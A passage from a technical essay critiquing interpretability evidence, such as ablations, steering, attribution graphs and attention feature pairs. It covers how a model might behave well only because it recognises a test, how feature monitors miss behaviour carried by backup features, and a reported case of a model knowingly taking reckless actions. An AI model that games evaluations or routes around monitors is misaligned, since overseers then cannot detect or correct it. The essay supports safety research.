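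Bayat Makou and colleagues think ACDC selects among routes that can replace one another, as it does with the branches of an OR. If so, a component's absence from a circuit is poor evidence that it plays no part in the behaviour. Someone who inspects one circuit and finds nothing alarming may have inspected only one of several routes.

They also found that a common scoring method makes circuits look better than they are. It keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, not just the selected connections, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. When a circuit's score is used to claim that a few connections are enough for a behaviour, that score may therefore depend on many other connections.

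### "Removing it removes the behaviour"

Adding a direction can produce a behaviour that removing the same direction doesn't stop. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found this pattern in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They put Gemma-2-9B in 948 situations with social pressure to agree, and told it to play one of three sycophantic characters or a neutral one. The affiliative character agrees out of warmth, the ingratiating one to win approval, and the conflict-avoiding one out of anxiety.

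For each character, Jain and colleagues took the eight main directions in which the activations at layer 18 differed from the neutral run, and added them to the neutral run. This reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour for the ingratiating character, 86% for the affiliative one and 40% for the conflict-avoiding one, though the last two figures varied enormously between situations. Deleting the 32 main directions at layer 22 had much less effect, changing the next-token prediction by 0.8%, 6.3% and 1.2%, respectively, of the change from zeroing the whole layer. They infer that the model encodes sycophancy redundantly.

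An OR would produce this gap between the effects of adding and removing the directions, but there are simpler explanations. The directions were deleted at only one layer and only at the last token, so later attention heads could still read the character's instructions from the prompt.

The comparison with a whole layer also makes almost any effect look small. Their group ablations imply that zeroing a layer causes a KL divergence of roughly 1.6 to 3.6. Near the end of the network, the sycophantic and neutral runs differ by only 0.05 to 0.11. If the same scale applies, removing a character's entire influence would score about 1% to 7%, so the low scores don't show that the behaviour survived. Scoring the text the model writes after the deletion would test the claim directly.

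Removing a behaviour can also succeed but damage much else in the model. In Li and Subramani's tests on six tasks, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did (5.4 points with a second discovery method). A large drop in accuracy after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the mechanism specific to that behaviour.

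Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied from prompt to prompt. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's prompts typically made up about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLPs. Preliminary results for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B resembled those for neurons. Removing a dangerous capability therefore involves a trade-off, because large components serve many tasks and small ones cover only some of the prompts.

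Li and Subramani also ablated only the heads and MLPs that belonged to one task's circuit and not another's. Addition was the only task for which this did much more damage to the task itself than to the others. For IOI and two other tasks, it did little more damage to the task than ablating a random set of the same size. The discovery method may have included the components exclusive to those circuits by mistake, or other components may back them up. Li and Subramani studied ordinary tasks, and they note that their results apply less directly to safety methods that change directions in a model's activations instead of whole components.

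### "No single ablation changes it, so no component does it"

Jain and colleagues also ablated 96 attention heads in six layers of Gemma-2-9B, first one at a time and then in groups. They found 26 heads whose ablation affected the affiliative character at least 1.5 times as much as the other two, and none that selectively affected either of the others. The next table shows the KL divergence for the affiliative character when they ablated heads in groups.

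| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| Top six heads | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| Top ten heads | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.96 |

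For the top ten heads, the ratio was 1.48 for the ingratiating character and 1.27 for the conflict-avoiding one. The effects of removing single heads are therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing several at once. This problem has been demonstrated, at least for one model and one measure.

The explanation is less certain. The study labels ratios above 1 synergistic and ratios below 1 redundant, and it describes heads 22.10, 22.11 and 18.5 as backups for one another. But the ratios come from removing heads, so backups should give ratios above 1, not below.

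All of the pair results could occur without an interaction, because KL divergence grows with the square of small logit shifts. If two ablations have single effects a and b, and their logit shifts simply add, the joint effect can be anything from (√a − √b)², when they push in opposite directions, to (√a + √b)², when they push in the same direction. From the sums in the table, the single effects are about 0.0095 for head 22.9 and 0.0085 for head 22.3. Without an interaction, ablating both could give anything from almost 0 to 0.036, and the measured value is 0.032. The other pairs whose single effects can be calculated from the table are also within their ranges.

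Heads that push the output in opposite directions would also explain the low ratios. Ablating heads 22.3 and 18.5 together changes the output less (a KL divergence of 0.002) than ablating either alone (about 0.0085 and 0.0065), whereas if they were backups for each other, ablating both would change it more. Repeating the ablations and measuring the logit difference between a sycophantic and an honest reply would show whether any of these heads interact and whether ablating them makes the model less sycophantic. KL divergence can't show whether sycophancy falls, because it measures only the size of a change.

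A null result from testing features one at a time is most misleading when an effect appears only in combination. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) amplified three SAE features in Llama-3.3-70B that they associate with manipulation, disregard for rules and acting without consequences. They measured the model's answers to 12 social scenarios on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most antisocial, and how often it accepted harm in 20 moral dilemmas. The table shows changes from the unsteered model.

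| Feature amplified | Social scenarios | Harm accepted for little benefit | Harm accepted for large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | +0.19 | +10 points | +16 points |
| Disregard for rules | +0.34 | 0 | +10 points |
| No consequences | +0.32 | +16 points | +30 points |
| Sum | +0.85 | +26 points | +56 points |
| All three together | +0.77 | +28 points | +30 points |

Berg and Lulla report a joint shift of 0.77 and single shifts that sum to 0.85, so the joint shift is slightly smaller than the sum, although they state that it is larger and call this synergy. The gap is probably within the noise, since there were only five runs per condition. In the dilemmas where harm brings a large benefit, the joint effect is well below the sum, because amplifying the third feature alone has as much effect as amplifying all three.

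Two scenarios do fit that description. Exploiting a misunderstanding rose from 2.0 to 3.6 with all three features but stayed near 2.0 with any one alone. Retaliating for an insult rose to 3.4 with all three, compared with at most 2.4 for a single feature. Relative to the sum of the single-feature effects, these two scenarios raise the joint average by about 0.22, so the other ten must together lower it by about 0.30. An average can therefore look additive even when some of the behaviours it covers appear only when features are combined. However, the model had to answer with a whole number, so small effects of single features could have gone unrecorded until they added up to a full step.

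The study also reports that amplifying the features, alone or together, didn't change the scores on the two deception scenarios, and suggests that deception uses separate pathways. But when the researchers told the model to play a manipulative character, it averaged 4.83 over all 12 scenarios, which requires a score of at least 3 on both deception scenarios, up from 1 in the unsteered model. So the model can give deceptive answers, and the three features might still contribute to them in combination with others that the researchers didn't amplify.

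### Suppressing representations in safety assessments

Developers now use evidence from inside a model when they assess new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the company's first use of mechanistic interpretability tools in such an assessment. An important use of this evidence is to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looked in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview for unspoken awareness of being evaluated, and then studied whether suppressing those representations changed its behaviour.

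The meaning of a null result in such a test depends on whether the researchers suppress the representations one at a time or together. Suppose a model has two representations of being tested, and either is enough to make it behave well. Suppressing each alone changes nothing, so an evaluator could conclude that the good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising the test. Suppressing both would show that it does. Joint suppression is a larger intervention, so researchers need to compare it with an intervention of the same total size along random directions. A system card that reports no change should therefore state whether the representations were suppressed separately or together, and how many were covered. This risk is inferred from an invented example, which doesn't show that any published assessment is wrong.

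### "A monitor on this feature will catch it"

Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs exactly when features A and B are both active. A is active on 10% of inputs, and both are active on 1%. Over 10,000 inputs, a monitor that flags A alone raises 1,000 alarms, and the behaviour occurs in 100 of those cases. The monitor catches every case, but nine in ten alarms are false. If people have to review each alarm, they may start to ignore them or raise the threshold until the monitor misses real cases.

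A simple monitor that covers both features solves the problem. If each feature is either 0 or 1, an alarm that goes off when their sum exceeds 1.5 detects the AND perfectly. An exclusive-or would need a product term or something equivalent, because no threshold on a weighted sum can separate its two active cases from the other two.

When either feature A or feature B is enough to produce a behaviour (an OR), a monitor on A alone misses the cases where only B is active. If A and B are each active on 1% of inputs and never together, the monitor raises no false alarms but misses half the cases. Its developers might not notice if all their test prompts happened to activate A. If developers ablate A and a backup takes over, the behaviour continues but the monitor on A no longer detects it.

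A signal can be useful for monitoring if it is reliably associated with a behaviour, but showing that it causes the behaviour requires more evidence. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses indicated Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive while it took them. A signal of this awareness could help detect such actions even if it has no influence on them. Whether suppressing the signal would change the actions could depend on what else is active in the model.

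### What attribution graphs leave out

Testing combinations would be easier with a map of how features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which map these effects for one prompt at a time. The method replaces a model's MLPs with the features of a cross-layer transcoder and traces the influence of each active feature on later features and on the output. It holds the attention patterns fixed to make these influences linear, so the graph can show what information an attention head moves but not why the head attends where it does.

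In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the year the Second World War ended from three options and answers "B". The graph traces the answer to the letter B next to the right option. It doesn't show how the model identified that option, because the relevant step determines where an attention head attends. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission makes the graphs essentially useless.

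Attention patterns depend on products of queries and keys. If a query feature has activation u and a key feature has activation v, their contribution to the score is u × v × w, where w depends on the head's weights. This is an AND, since the contribution is zero if either feature is off. Because the graph holds the pattern fixed, it omits each feature's individual effect on the pattern as well as their interaction.

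The edges that do appear don't show how inputs combine. Suppose a feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 1. If two earlier features each contribute 0.7, both must be active (AND). If each contributes 1.4, either is enough (OR). Both graphs contain two equal positive edges, so a reader can tell them apart only by comparing the edges with the threshold.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features, so explaining a hallucination requires knowing why the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that a single ablation would activate. This would find some backups, much as conditional co-ablation does, but it would miss any that activate only after two components are ablated.

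The graph represents whatever the transcoder doesn't capture as error nodes, which have no explanation. In one case, the model refused a request written in scrambled text. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

### Pairs of features in attention

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of the gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of query and key features. These contributions, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors, sum exactly to the score. In the multiple-choice example, a key-side feature for correct answers raises the score, and raises it more when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

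In another example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both prompts contain features for a colour and for the fruit, and the answer depends on whether the two match. Some attention heads attend more when "yellow" is paired with "banana", and others when "red" is. Changing the colour features that these heads receive was enough to reverse the answer.

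Kamath and colleagues also found signs of compensation. To stop the model from copying the name "Sally" from earlier in a prompt, they had to intervene on 3% to 10% of its heads. When they fixed the attention patterns of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that later heads normally start attending when earlier ones stop. If so, fixing attention patterns both leaves out an explanation and hides some of the model's backups.

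Such pairs occur in behaviours that matter for safety. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary work on 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the user also stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%. In an attention head that normally selects the right option, a query feature for refusing and redirecting combined with a key feature for harm to lower the attention score. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature did not interact notably with the feature for correct answers, so reading either feature's label alone would not have revealed how the model comes to withhold the answer.

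The method explains attention scores, not the final attention weights, which also depend on how the scores compare across tokens. It doesn't automatically identify tokens that a head would have attended to if something hadn't suppressed them. The number of feature pairs also grows with the square of the number of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) aim for a more compact description in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They split the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, and the score is high when the query and key align within one of them.

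### When single effects are enough

Interactions make some claims much less reliable than others. If ablating a feature changes a behaviour on a given set of prompts, that finding holds however the feature interacts with the rest of the model. It becomes doubtful only when extended to other prompts or combinations of features. A null result is more fragile, because a single backup feature can hide the ablated feature's effect.

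Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) make a claim in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that is narrow enough for single effects to support. They test whether agreeing with a user's false statement, agreeing with a true one and praising the user come from one mechanism. For each behaviour, they subtract the average activation when it is absent from the average when it is present, then steer the model along the resulting direction. In Qwen3-30B, each direction strongly changed its own behaviour and hardly affected the other two, and two smaller models gave similar results. Steering a single shared mechanism would have changed all three behaviours together, so the result is good evidence against one, even without pair terms.

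The same experiment wouldn't show that the effect of steering against two of these behaviours at once will equal the sum of their separate effects. Ma and colleagues found large departures from additivity when they combined steering directions, though they measured accuracy, which can exaggerate such departures.

Single effects are also often enough for ranking. In Ma and colleagues' tests, they put random subsets of SAE features in almost the right order, so they are a reasonable way to choose which components to examine first. Leaving a low-ranked component for later does little harm, but declaring it irrelevant to a dangerous behaviour requires a test that turns it off together with its possible substitutes.
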